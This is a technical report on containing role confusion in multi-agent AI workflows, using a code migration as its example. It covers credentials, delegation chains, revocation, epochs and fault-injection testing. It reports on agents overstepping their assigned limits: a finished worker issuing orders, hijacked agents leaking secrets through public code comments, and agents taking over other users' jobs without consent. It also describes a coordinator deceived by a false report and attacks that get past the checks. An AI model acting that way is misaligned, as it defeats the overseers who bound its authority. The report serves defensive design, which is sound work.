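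*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes similar checks before any agent action that moves data. Its credentials also limit the kinds of data an agent may handle and where it may send that data. In five tests, an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The program refused all five attempts, which a plain list of permitted destinations had let through. Permissions therefore need to be fairly specific. W3 can't use its credential to edit W1's code because the credential names the third service, but a general permission to "edit" would have allowed it.

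### Issuing credentials and proving who holds them

The issuer must verify that it is giving W3's credential to W3. Companies already solve a similar problem for ordinary programs with workload identity, which gives each running program a name and a way to prove it. SPIFFE is a widely used set of specifications for this. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. Before issuing anything, the identity system checks facts about the program, such as where it is running and which software it is. It then provides a short-lived credential with a fresh key, and renews both automatically.

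Their draft also bars the language model from accessing the credentials. In the example, the harness would hold W3's private key and sign W3's requests, so the model could not leak the key or give it to another agent that asked.

The second check matters because many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. To stop a copied credential from working on its own, the sender signs a proof for each request with its private key. In one format that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the proof contains the intended receiver, an expiry time, a unique ID and a fingerprint of the credential. A thief who copies C2's credential can't make a new proof without C2's private key. If the thief also copies an old proof, the repository can refuse it because its ID has already been used.

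This protection depends on how well agents are separated from one another. For *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a program that checks agents' credentials and attacked it in 11 ways, including forgery and replay. All 11 attacks failed, but a stolen credential worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this as a stated assumption rather than a flaw, which is reasonable for programs on separate machines.

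This assumption is less likely to hold for a team of agents on one machine. Some Claude Code workers run inside the lead's process, so a system that identifies agents by process would give the lead and those workers the same identity. The harness would have to keep a separate key for each agent and use it only for that agent's requests. If W3 can run shell commands, the keys also have to be stored where those commands can't access them.

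### Passing on part of an agent's authority

Suppose C2 assigns the second service to W2, and W2 starts a helper, H1, to run the tests. H1 needs some authority, but it shouldn't get all of W2's. DelegateGuard enforces this with a rule for every new grant:

actions(child) ⊆ actions(parent)

depth(child) < depth(parent)

The child's permitted actions, data and destinations must all be among the parent's. W2 can let H1 run tests but not merge, because W2 doesn't have permission to merge. Depth is the number of further times an agent may pass authority on, so it falls at each step until it reaches zero.

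The rule is awkward for role-based teams because the coordinator ends up with every permission in the workflow. C2 can give W2 permission to edit code only if C2 has that permission itself. Alternatively, C2 could request a worker, and the issuer would supply the permissions from a fixed list for that worker's role. This suits the migration better, since its roles are known in advance. Narrowing is more useful for unplanned helpers like H1.

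**Token exchange.** OAuth is the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another. An extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. The program sends a subject token, which identifies the party it is working for, and can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. After C2 has delegated to W2 and W2 to H1, the main fields of H1's token could be:

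```
subject: the user
scope:   test the second service
actor:   H1
    earlier actor: W2
        earlier actor: C2
```

The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token identifies only the subject. If every agent in the migration used impersonation, the repository would receive all their requests in the user's name and couldn't distinguish C2 from W3.

The test server that receives H1's token has to verify that a trusted issuer made it, and that it is meant for this server, is in date and has a scope that covers the test. The server also has to check that the sender is H1. It must not base its decision on W2 or C2, because under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", so only the issuer can check whether W2 was entitled to start H1.

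Jones and colleagues require the issuer to validate the subject token and any actor token, but they let whoever runs the issuer decide whether to check that both came from the same job. An issuer that skips this check could combine tokens from two jobs and sign a chain of delegation that never happened. An optional field naming who may act for the subject can help prevent this. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), proposes shared rules for preserving and validating the whole chain.

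**Macaroons.** A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict but not widen, without contacting the issuer. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use macaroons to delegate between agents. The method relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret with some text to produce a short code and that nobody can practically run backwards. If the issuer's secret is *K*, H1's macaroon could come from these steps:

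*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "migration, epoch 8")

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only edit or test the second service")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only test")

C2 starts with *s*₀, adds the first restriction and gives W2 the text with *s*₁. W2 adds the second restriction and gives H1 the text with *s*₂. H1 could restrict the token further by computing *s*₃. To remove "only test", it would need *s*₁, which it can't recover from *s*₂.

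When H1 uses the macaroon, the issuer recomputes the codes from *K* and the text. In the design by Veski and colleagues, the issuer also checks that the named senders and recipients form an unbroken chain. The action must be in every permission list along that chain, and every agent named in the chain must have the right to perform it. W2's and C2's permissions therefore count at this point, unlike under the OAuth rule.

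Adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds in their tests, compared with 0.30 for token exchange. The difference hardly matters yet, because a full request in their prototype took 10.8 seconds on average, about 10 of them in model calls. The method also still depends on the issuer, because only the issuer knows *K* and each service has to check with it before acting.

Each agent's own code adds the agent's name to the macaroon, and Veski and colleagues assume that this code is honest. If it isn't, W3 could add the name "C2". For less trusted settings, they suggest that network software beside each agent add the names, or that every agent sign its own step.

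### How long a finished worker keeps its authority

When W3 finishes, the harness can stop renewing its credential and let it expire, or the issuer can withdraw the credential and notify every receiver. Kasselman and colleagues prefer short-lived credentials because these avoid much of the work of withdrawal.

The two methods can be compared by how long W3 can still act after it finishes. If a credential lasts for time *L* and W3 finishes at a random point in that period, W3 keeps its authority for another *L*/2 on average and *L* at most. With a revocation list, which names withdrawn credentials, that time depends on how often the receiver fetches the list.

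| Method | Average time left | Longest time left |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour credential | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| One-hour credential, list fetched every five minutes | about 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One-minute credential | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Receiver asks the issuer about every request | almost none | almost none |

The login worker from the start of the report woke ten minutes after it had finished. By then, a one-hour credential would still have been valid about five times in six, but a one-minute credential would always have expired. W3 woke after an hour, when even a one-hour credential would have expired.

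An expiring credential ends a worker's authority only if renewal stops. A workload identity system renews a program's credential while the program is running, and the program may well keep running after the worker finishes its task. The issuer should therefore check the harness's record of the task before each renewal.

Token exchange can also extend a worker's authority by accident. If W2's token expires at 14:20 and W2 exchanges it at 14:19 for a one-hour token for its helper, H1, then H1 can keep working until 15:19. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't tightly link the two tokens and that withdrawing one doesn't generally withdraw the other. An issuer can prevent the extra time by never letting the new token expire later than the old one.

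Very short lifetimes also make the team more dependent on the issuer. Over an eight-hour job, C2 and the three workers would need 1,920 one-minute credentials between them, compared with 32 one-hour ones. Issuing them takes few resources, but a two-minute fault at the issuer would leave the whole team, including C2, without credentials. A revocation list has a different weakness, because if the repository can't fetch a new one, it has to use the old list or refuse everybody. For the migration, it would be sensible to use longer-lived credentials for editing and to check with the issuer directly before each merge or deployment, since these are rare and can wait.

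On every action, the DelegateGuard prototype checks that the agent's grant and every grant above it are still active. It has no expiry times. Tran-Truong and colleagues designed this check partly for workers that wake after someone has cancelled the job. In five tests of that situation, DelegateGuard stopped the worker every time, while the list of permitted destinations never did.

Cancelling everything below a grant is right when the whole job ends, but it would be disruptive when the coordinator changes. If the workers' grants came from C1, withdrawing C1's authority would stop W1, W2 and W3 mid-task. The issuer could avoid this by attaching the workers' grants to the workflow instead of to C1. In CAPMAS, the issuer can withdraw a macaroon at once by cancelling its request ID, but every macaroon made from that request has the same ID, so stopping W3 alone would require a separate ID for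 each worker.

### Standards in late 2026

Identity is the most settled part. SPIFFE is widely used for ordinary software, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has taken up its use for agents. By September 2026, the group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group is working on the document, which is not yet a finished standard.

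Delegation is less settled. Token exchange is a published standard, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types, or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), also still a draft in March, proposes a way to carry the identities of the user and the program through a series of calls within one trusted domain.

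There are many proposals. According to IETF minutes (2026), a member of its OAuth group asked Claude in June to find drafts about agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months, described in the minutes as an "overwhelming amount". A proposed IETF charter for the group now lists "Complex Delegation" as a topic.

Other bodies have mostly published guidance and plans. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), which describes what companies could already use to secure agents and which problems remained, including recursive delegation, where agents delegate to agents that delegate again. In a March 2026 reply to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the foundation said it was focusing on the gap between what people expect and what developers have implemented (OpenID Foundation,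 2026).

In February, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a demonstration with commercially available products, and the aim is a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, Galluzzo (2026) was still presenting the feedback and next steps in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

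The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a common format for messages between agents. Veski and colleagues used it in their prototype and added macaroons because, they say, A2A doesn't target authentication between agents. A company that needs proof of a coordinator's role would therefore have to add a similar mechanism to A2A.

The role itself has the least support. Jones and colleagues define no field for a coordinator's role or an epoch. A company can add such fields for its own repository, but another company's software wouldn't be able to interpret them.

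The defaults available to developers are further behind. Dantuluri and Sundi drew up eight requirements, including narrowing authority at each delegation, short-lived credentials and checks outside the model. They found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, met none of them by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, met one fully and five partly. It provides short-lived tokens, each tied to one server, but doesn't narrow authority as it passes from agent to agent.

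Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product in this area. They tested only LangGraph, and for the other frameworks they read the code or the specification. Their result is still believable because none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. Developers can add these controls themselves.

IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by people behind the IETF draft, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. This is fair for identity, where the parts exist but few agent systems seem to have put them together. It is too optimistic about delegation chains, whose rules are still in draft. Reid and colleagues also count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

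### The confused deputy

Suppose that instead of trying to merge, W3 tells C2 that all three services have passed their tests and that C2 should deploy. C2's model accepts this and requests the deployment. The signature is valid, the key is C2's, the epoch is current and deployment is on the list. Every check passes because C2 really is the coordinator, and the service goes live too early because C2 has acted as a confused deputy for W3.

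The classic answer from capability-based security is that whoever makes a request should also supply the authority for it. If C2 acted on W3's message with W3's credential, the deployment would fail. This approach works well when a deputy does something the requester could have done itself, such as reading a file. It doesn't work for merging or deploying, because no worker is allowed to do either. A coordinator's job is to use its own authority based on what workers report.

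The next best option is to narrow C2's authority. The issuer could replace C2's general permission to deploy with one that works once, for one version of the code, and only after the test server has recorded a pass for all three services. W3's message would then make no difference, because the evidence would come from the test server.

Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled a worker. The worker could reach all 8,100 actions in the system with an ordinary bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with a narrowed credential. They report that this approach also blocks confused deputy attacks. However, narrowing a credential only prevents misuse outside the grant. A hijacked agent can still do whatever its grant allows, and a coordinator needs dangerous permissions to do its job.

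Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two small open models, which proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases. DelegateGuard blocked every one, but this is limited evidence of its value because each action was outside the agent's grant and, as the researchers acknowledge, the program blocks those by design. They then tried 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the grant. Eighteen leaked secret data with no control in place, compared with three when DelegateGuard was used.

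All three leaks went through comments on a public code repository, where the agent had permission to post. A filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped all 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. In longer conversations with one of the models, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and the agents completed every legitimate task. The nine remaining leaks were again all in code review.

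The researchers also prove that this limit applies to any check that ignores content. If an agent may post to a public page, a harmless comment and one that contains a secret can have the same sender, purpose, declared data type and destination. A check that uses only those fields must return the same result for both. The same reasoning applies to merging, because the repository receives "C2, epoch 8, merge the third service" whether W3's code is sound or would corrupt the database.

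Mistakes in the original grant are just as serious. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the checking program worked as before. A credential that lists "deploy" for workers, perhaps because someone added it for convenience during testing, would also let W3 through.

Orders between agents are harder to control than merges. A harness can require a coordinator's credential for the tool that assigns tasks, but W3 can still send W2 an ordinary message suggesting that W2 take over W1's service. Software can't reliably distinguish a suggestion from an order, and W2 has permission to write messages and edit code. If W2's credential names only the second service, it can at least prevent W2 from editing W1's.

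For an action as serious as deployment, the issuer can ask the user to confirm. Kasselman and colleagues hold that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is sufficient only if it leads to a grant from the server that issues authority. An invented approval in C2's context would then have no effect. But if the user sees only C2's summary, and C2 based it on W3's report, the user may approve the deployment for the same wrong reason that C2 did.

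## Combining the safeguards in one workflow

A false report can get past signed credentials, so a workflow needs other safeguards too. A company can help agents keep to their roles with clearer prompts, labels and training. Or it can accept that agents will sometimes get their roles wrong, and limit the damage when they do.

The case for improving the agents is that most of their work never reaches a check. Software can block W3's merge, but it can't make W3 useful or give a coordinator good judgement. Good instructions can also help a lot. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested teams in which each agent worked for a different person. In one set of tests, agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar and rebook anyone who lost a slot. The agents often offered a later date or a waiting-list place instead. Adding three instructions, including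 one against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% with Claude Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5.

Limiting the damage matters because 95% is too low for something like a deployment. The figure also applies to only one model and one set of prompts, and the next update could change it. Microsoft admits that role drift remains unsolved in Squad, where an agent assigned only to fix a test may start redesigning the login system. Squad's developers treat a rule in a prompt as a request and a hook as an enforced limit. A hook is code that runs before a tool call and can block it. When a reviewer rejects a file, for example, a hook can stop the agent that wrote it from editing it again, so another agent or a person has to take over. The hook works even if the agent that wrote the file has started acting as the reviewer.

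But a hook covers only the actions its developers thought of, so nothing stopped Marcano's confused worker from restoring code changes. It therefore makes sense to use software checks for the few actions that could do serious damage and to rely on the agents for most of the rest.

### Assigned roles and named leaders

Giving agents job titles is the simplest way to help them keep to their roles, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In August 2026, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In one version of the prompt, it told the agents to form teams. In another, it prescribed teams such as core programming, art direction and play-testing. In a third, it named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent. The prompt made little difference, and the games were bad in every version.

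The choice of model mattered far more. In runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests to merge code and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged. Newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mainly by keeping to their own files, whereas Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. Anthropic didn't publish separate figures for the three prompts or report whether agents obeyed the chief executive. A game can also turn out badly for reasons unrelated to who is in charge, which could hide a modest benefit from the roles.

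A lead clearly helped in one of the tests by Paliskara and colleagues. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and the agents shared a token budget too small for all the jobs. Without a lead, teams achieved 30% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. Many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the team size and set-up. Leads helped whether they had sole control of the jobs or could only give advice.

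However, even the plainest version of the lead's instructions told it to spend the budget where it would do the most good and to decide within 15 minutes. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of having a lead from the effect of having a rule for setting priorities.

Another test comes closer to doing so. Four agents each had to repair a piece of code and merge it before a release deadline. In the hardest scenario, the automatic checks needed 130 minutes on a single test machine that was available for only 105. The table shows the value of the merged code as a share of the best feasible plan.

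| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving all four users | 79% | 79% |
| Four agents, no lead | 65% | 55% |
| Lead with no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Lead and agents know the priority order | 45% | 67% |
| Agents know the order, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| Agents know the order and must drop the last item, no lead | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the order, and the lead drops the last item | 95% | 96% |

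A lead with no guidance made the results worse. The only team arrangement that worked very well for both models combined a lead, a stated order and a definite decision about what to leave out. Most of the arrangements with a stated order had only about five runs each, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

Group bookings and food orders needed a different fix. One user would make a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, but another user's agent often checked out before reading the message about it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases under several conditions. When only a lead could check out, 47.4% of the reruns with Opus 5 honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when nothing changed. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 29.4% and 30.3%. When software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the figures rose to 73.1% with Opus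 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5.

These results may differ because a lead helps when the team lacks a decision and the lead has what it needs to make one. The lead in the budget test had a rule for choosing between jobs. The chief executive in Anthropic's trials had a title but probably no better idea than the others of what makes a good game. The lead at checkout could miss an unread message as easily as any other agent. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in their tasks, models and scoring. The agents in *Worse Together* also served users with competing wishes, while W1, W2 and W3 all work for one company. None of these tests measured role confusion.

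*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compares structures with tighter controls. Five arrangements of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, forecast the outcomes of the same 100 prediction markets, with the same tools and prompt template. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

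| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Coordinator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Repeated rounds until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The coordinator cost about three times as much as simple averaging, with no visible benefit. But the task was forecasting, where an agent that oversteps its role can't deploy anything, so the results are only weak evidence on whether a coordinator makes a workflow safer.

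In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues against assigning roles, at least for strong models. In one comparison, 16 agents worked in a fixed order, and each chose its own role after reading the earlier agents' finished work. A model judged the results 12% to 14% better than those of teams in which a coordinator assigned the roles. In a separate test, free choice of roles helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly but lowered the score of GLM-5, an open-weight model, from 0.574 to 0.519.

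The larger gain may come from better information rather than freedom to choose a role. Agents working in sequence could read earlier agents' work, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel. The best forecasting arrangement also passed finished work from one stage to the next. This suggests giving each migration worker the finished results it needs, which doesn't require letting it choose its role.

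Assigning roles doesn't prevent role confusion either. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents with different roles and abilities in an online game. They used four models, none of them among the leading models of 2026. The best one completed 52.0% of the tasks, and role confusion was a recurring failure.

### A program as coordinator

The coordinator could be an ordinary program instead of an agent. It would start W1, W2 and W3, wait until all three services pass their tests, merge the code and start the deployment. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues in general for having a program control the workflow, because repeating, branching, ordering and stopping have to happen exactly as specified. A model can't guarantee that, since it samples its output.

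Replacing the orchestrating agent with a program would prevent several role errors. The program wouldn't drift into doing the workers' tasks or lose its list of workers when a harness summarised its context. It also wouldn't treat W2's "start the deployment" as permission, because it would always wait for the test results. But W3 could still resume and give W2 orders, and W2 could follow them. Two copies of the program could also run at once, as GitHub's file servers did, so it would still need epochs.

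In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) compared the two kinds of control on translating programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. In one version a fixed program decided the order of the steps, and in the other the model did. Both versions used the same models, prompts and tools.

| Model | Tests passed: program in control | Tests passed: model in control | Runs passing every test: program in control | Runs passing every test: model in control |
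|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

Lwin and Kumar emphasise that the program had slightly better worst cases and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. But the model produced fully working translations more often, which probably matters more to someone who needs the code to run. The evidence is also indirect, because the system had only one agent, with no workers to coordinate.

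The main drawback of a program is that it is less flexible. If W1 discovers that its service shares data with a fourth service missing from the plan, a coordinating model can add a worker and change the order. A program would need a rule for this case. Without one, it would stop or, worse, carry on with the old plan.

Some designs compromise between the two. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes the workflow once, and a program then runs it without calling the model again. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) starts with agents and turns the steps that have proved reliable into fixed code. It puts token use at 10,000 to 50,000 for work directed by agents, 1,000 to 5,000 for a mixed workflow, and zero for a fully fixed one.

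For the migration, a model could write and revise the plan while a program controlled merging and deployment. A new plan would take effect only after the program had checked it against a few rules, for example that each service has exactly one worker and that nothing goes live before all the tests pass.

### A complete design for the migration

The proposed design below combines the safeguards for the case in which W3 becomes a second coordinator. Researchers have tested several of its parts, but nobody appears to have tested them all together. C1 is still the coordinator, in epoch 7.

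The harness's role record should be enough to stop the problem. It lists W3 as a finished worker that handled the third service and reports to C1. When W2 asks W3 about the date format, the harness sees in the record that W3 has finished, so it leaves W3's session closed and sends the question to C1.

If the company lets finished workers answer questions instead, the harness wakes W3 with its recorded role restored. W3 may still start giving orders.

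**Message envelope.** W3 answers W2 and adds an order. The harness puts the message in an envelope, a set of fields that W3 can't write:

```
from:    W3 (worker, third service, finished)
to:      W2
epoch:   7
kind:    answer to a question
text:    The date format is year-month-day. W1 has
         fallen behind, so take over its service.
```

A real assignment has a different message kind, which the harness uses only when the coordinator calls the assignment tool. Under W2's instructions, no other message can change its task. The envelope gives W2 good reason to refuse the order, but W2 still reads the envelope as text and may follow the order anyway.

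W2 tries to edit W1's service. W2's epoch is current, but its credential covers only the second service. W3 may also try to merge the code, which its credential doesn't cover.

**Tool check.** A gateway in front of the repository checks every request against the credential and the epoch, and refuses both requests. Neither agent has another route to the repository. The refusal sent to W2 includes the facts that W1 still has the first service and that C1 is the coordinator, which gives W2 a reason to return to its own work.

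**Alert and log.** The gateway records each refusal with the agent's identity, its recorded role, the epoch, the requested action and the last messages the agent received. A single refused edit may be a slip, but if W2 attempts one just after a message from W3, the timing suggests that W3 caused it. The harness then alerts C1 and the person responsible for the job, and pauses W3, which has no unfinished work to lose.

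The table applies the same design to the four forms of role confusion and to two mistakes that aren't about roles.

| Case | First safeguard | If that fails | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3 is wrong about its own role | The harness keeps W3's session closed or restores its role | The tool check refuses W3's assignments, merges and deployments | Bad advice to other workers |
| W2 is wrong about W3's role | The envelope shows that W3 is a worker | W2's credential doesn't cover W1's service | Wasted work on W2's own service |
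| The software records W3 as coordinator | The issuer refuses to appoint a second coordinator in the same epoch | A person notices the entry in the log | Anything a coordinator may do, if the record also removes C1 |
| C1 and C2 both act as coordinator | The epoch check refuses C1's requests | The harness closes C1's session | Emails and other actions that nothing checks for an epoch |
| C1 is the rightful coordinator but has a wrong plan | No role check applies | Tests or a person may catch it | Any fault that both miss |
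| C1 believes a false report from W2 | Deployment requires results from the test server | A person reviews the deployment | Any fault that both miss |

A wrong entry in the role record is the most dangerous of the four forms, because the harness uses that record to restore roles, fill in envelopes and request credentials. If the record wrongly names W3 as coordinator, the restored role, envelopes and credentials will all contain the same error.

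The safeguards are therefore less independent than they look. Suppose three checks each miss 5% of errors. If their misses were unrelated, all three would miss the same error once in 8,000 cases. But if all three read the same record, and that record is wrong once in 100 cases, they will fail together at least 80 times as often. A sensible precaution is to let only the service that appoints coordinators change that part of the record, and to require a person's approval for changes outside a normal takeover.

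### Testing with deliberate faults

A company could run this design for months without finding out whether it works, because the errors may be rare. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives rarity as one reason to inject faults on purpose. It adds that errors that depend on timing are hard to reproduce, and that waiting for them in a live system is dangerous.

Testing four faults would cover most of the design. Each could be repeated many times in a test copy of the migration that has no access to live data.

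| Fault | How to cause it | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Paused coordinator | Hold back C1's model reply until C2 has taken over, then release it | Actions from the old epoch that take effect, C1's attempts after a refusal, and minutes without a coordinator |
| Resumed worker | Wake W3 with a question an hour after it finishes | Orders that W3 gives, and orders that W2 follows |
| Swapped labels | Swap W1's and W2's names in the text C1 reads and, in separate runs, in the role record | Tasks and permissions that go to the wrong worker |
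| Compaction during a task | Force a summary just after W3 receives its assignment | Missing or altered role text, and later actions outside W3's role |

Some tools for this already exist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can delay a chosen agent's model call and mark the delay in the record of the run, which is close to what the paused-coordinator test needs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers ten types of fault, including tasks sent to the wrong agent and contexts that overflow. Its 275 runs include fault-free runs on the same inputs, so researchers can see what each fault changed.

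The company should also test with some safeguards switched off. If the harness always keeps W3's session closed, the resumed-worker test will never reach the envelope or the tool check, and either could be broken without anyone knowing. For a fair comparison, each version of the design should be tested with the same faults at the same points. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) similarly generates its faults from a shared set of random seeds.

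Operators should count an agent's attempts to act outside its role separately from the attempts that succeed. If W3 tries to merge in 20 of 100 runs and the gateway refuses every time, W3 is bad at keeping to its role but the repository is well protected. A later change to the gateway could let such attempts succeed.

Task scores are a poor measure of whether agents keep to their roles. In the budget test by Paliskara and colleagues, agents could stop or shrink jobs that belonged to other users. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did it. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so a company that judged agents only by their final score might prefer those that take over other agents' work.

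A few clean runs also prove little. After 60 runs with no failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs with no failure. Even then, the result applies only to the faults, models and software versions tested.

### Delays, refusals and upkeep

The checks themselves add little delay, since comparing an epoch or a signature takes far less time than a model call. The longer delays come from waiting for a stalled coordinator's lease to expire, briefing a new worker to replace a closed one, or waiting for a person to approve a deployment, which may take an hour. Extra checking by agents is also slow, and it more than doubled the average time per task in one test by Mao and colleagues.

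The checks will also refuse some valid requests. W1 might need to change a file that the first two services share, but its credential covers only the first. If the team made 400 tool calls a day and the checks wrongly refused 1% of them, someone or something would have to handle four interruptions a day. Letting C1 request temporary access to that one file is better than giving every worker permission to edit everything, which would let W2 take over W1's service again. Because a gateway that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, the fault-free test runs should count refusals of valid requests.

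Upkeep is probably the largest burden over time. Someone has to update the permissions when roles change, protect the keys, read the alerts and rerun the tests after each update to the model or the harness. Squad's developers found that no single layer was enough, so it combines role descriptions, routing rules, limited tools, write guards, blocks on rejected authors, automatic tests and human review. Each of these layers can break or go out of date.

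Some companies can avoid much of this by using fewer agents. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent that had the same model and tools. Five scored 2.56 to 11.29 percentage points lower than the single agent, and the sixth scored about the same. On a separate set of tasks, a workflow that the system generated as it ran scored more than 20 points above the best fixed team, but the two used different models. Multiple agents can still be worthwhile, but a company should check that a task needs them before building a system to manage their roles.

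Short runs with frequent human checks are another option. *Compiled AI* cites a survey of 306 practitioners, 68% of whom let agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes.

A small team with a person nearby probably doesn't need the full design. For the migration, the company could start by keeping a role record, closing the sessions of finished workers, and letting only the coordinator merge and deploy. Epochs are worth adding when software can replace the coordinator automatically. Signed credentials matter most when agents run on several machines or belong to different companies, because no single harness can then verify all of them.
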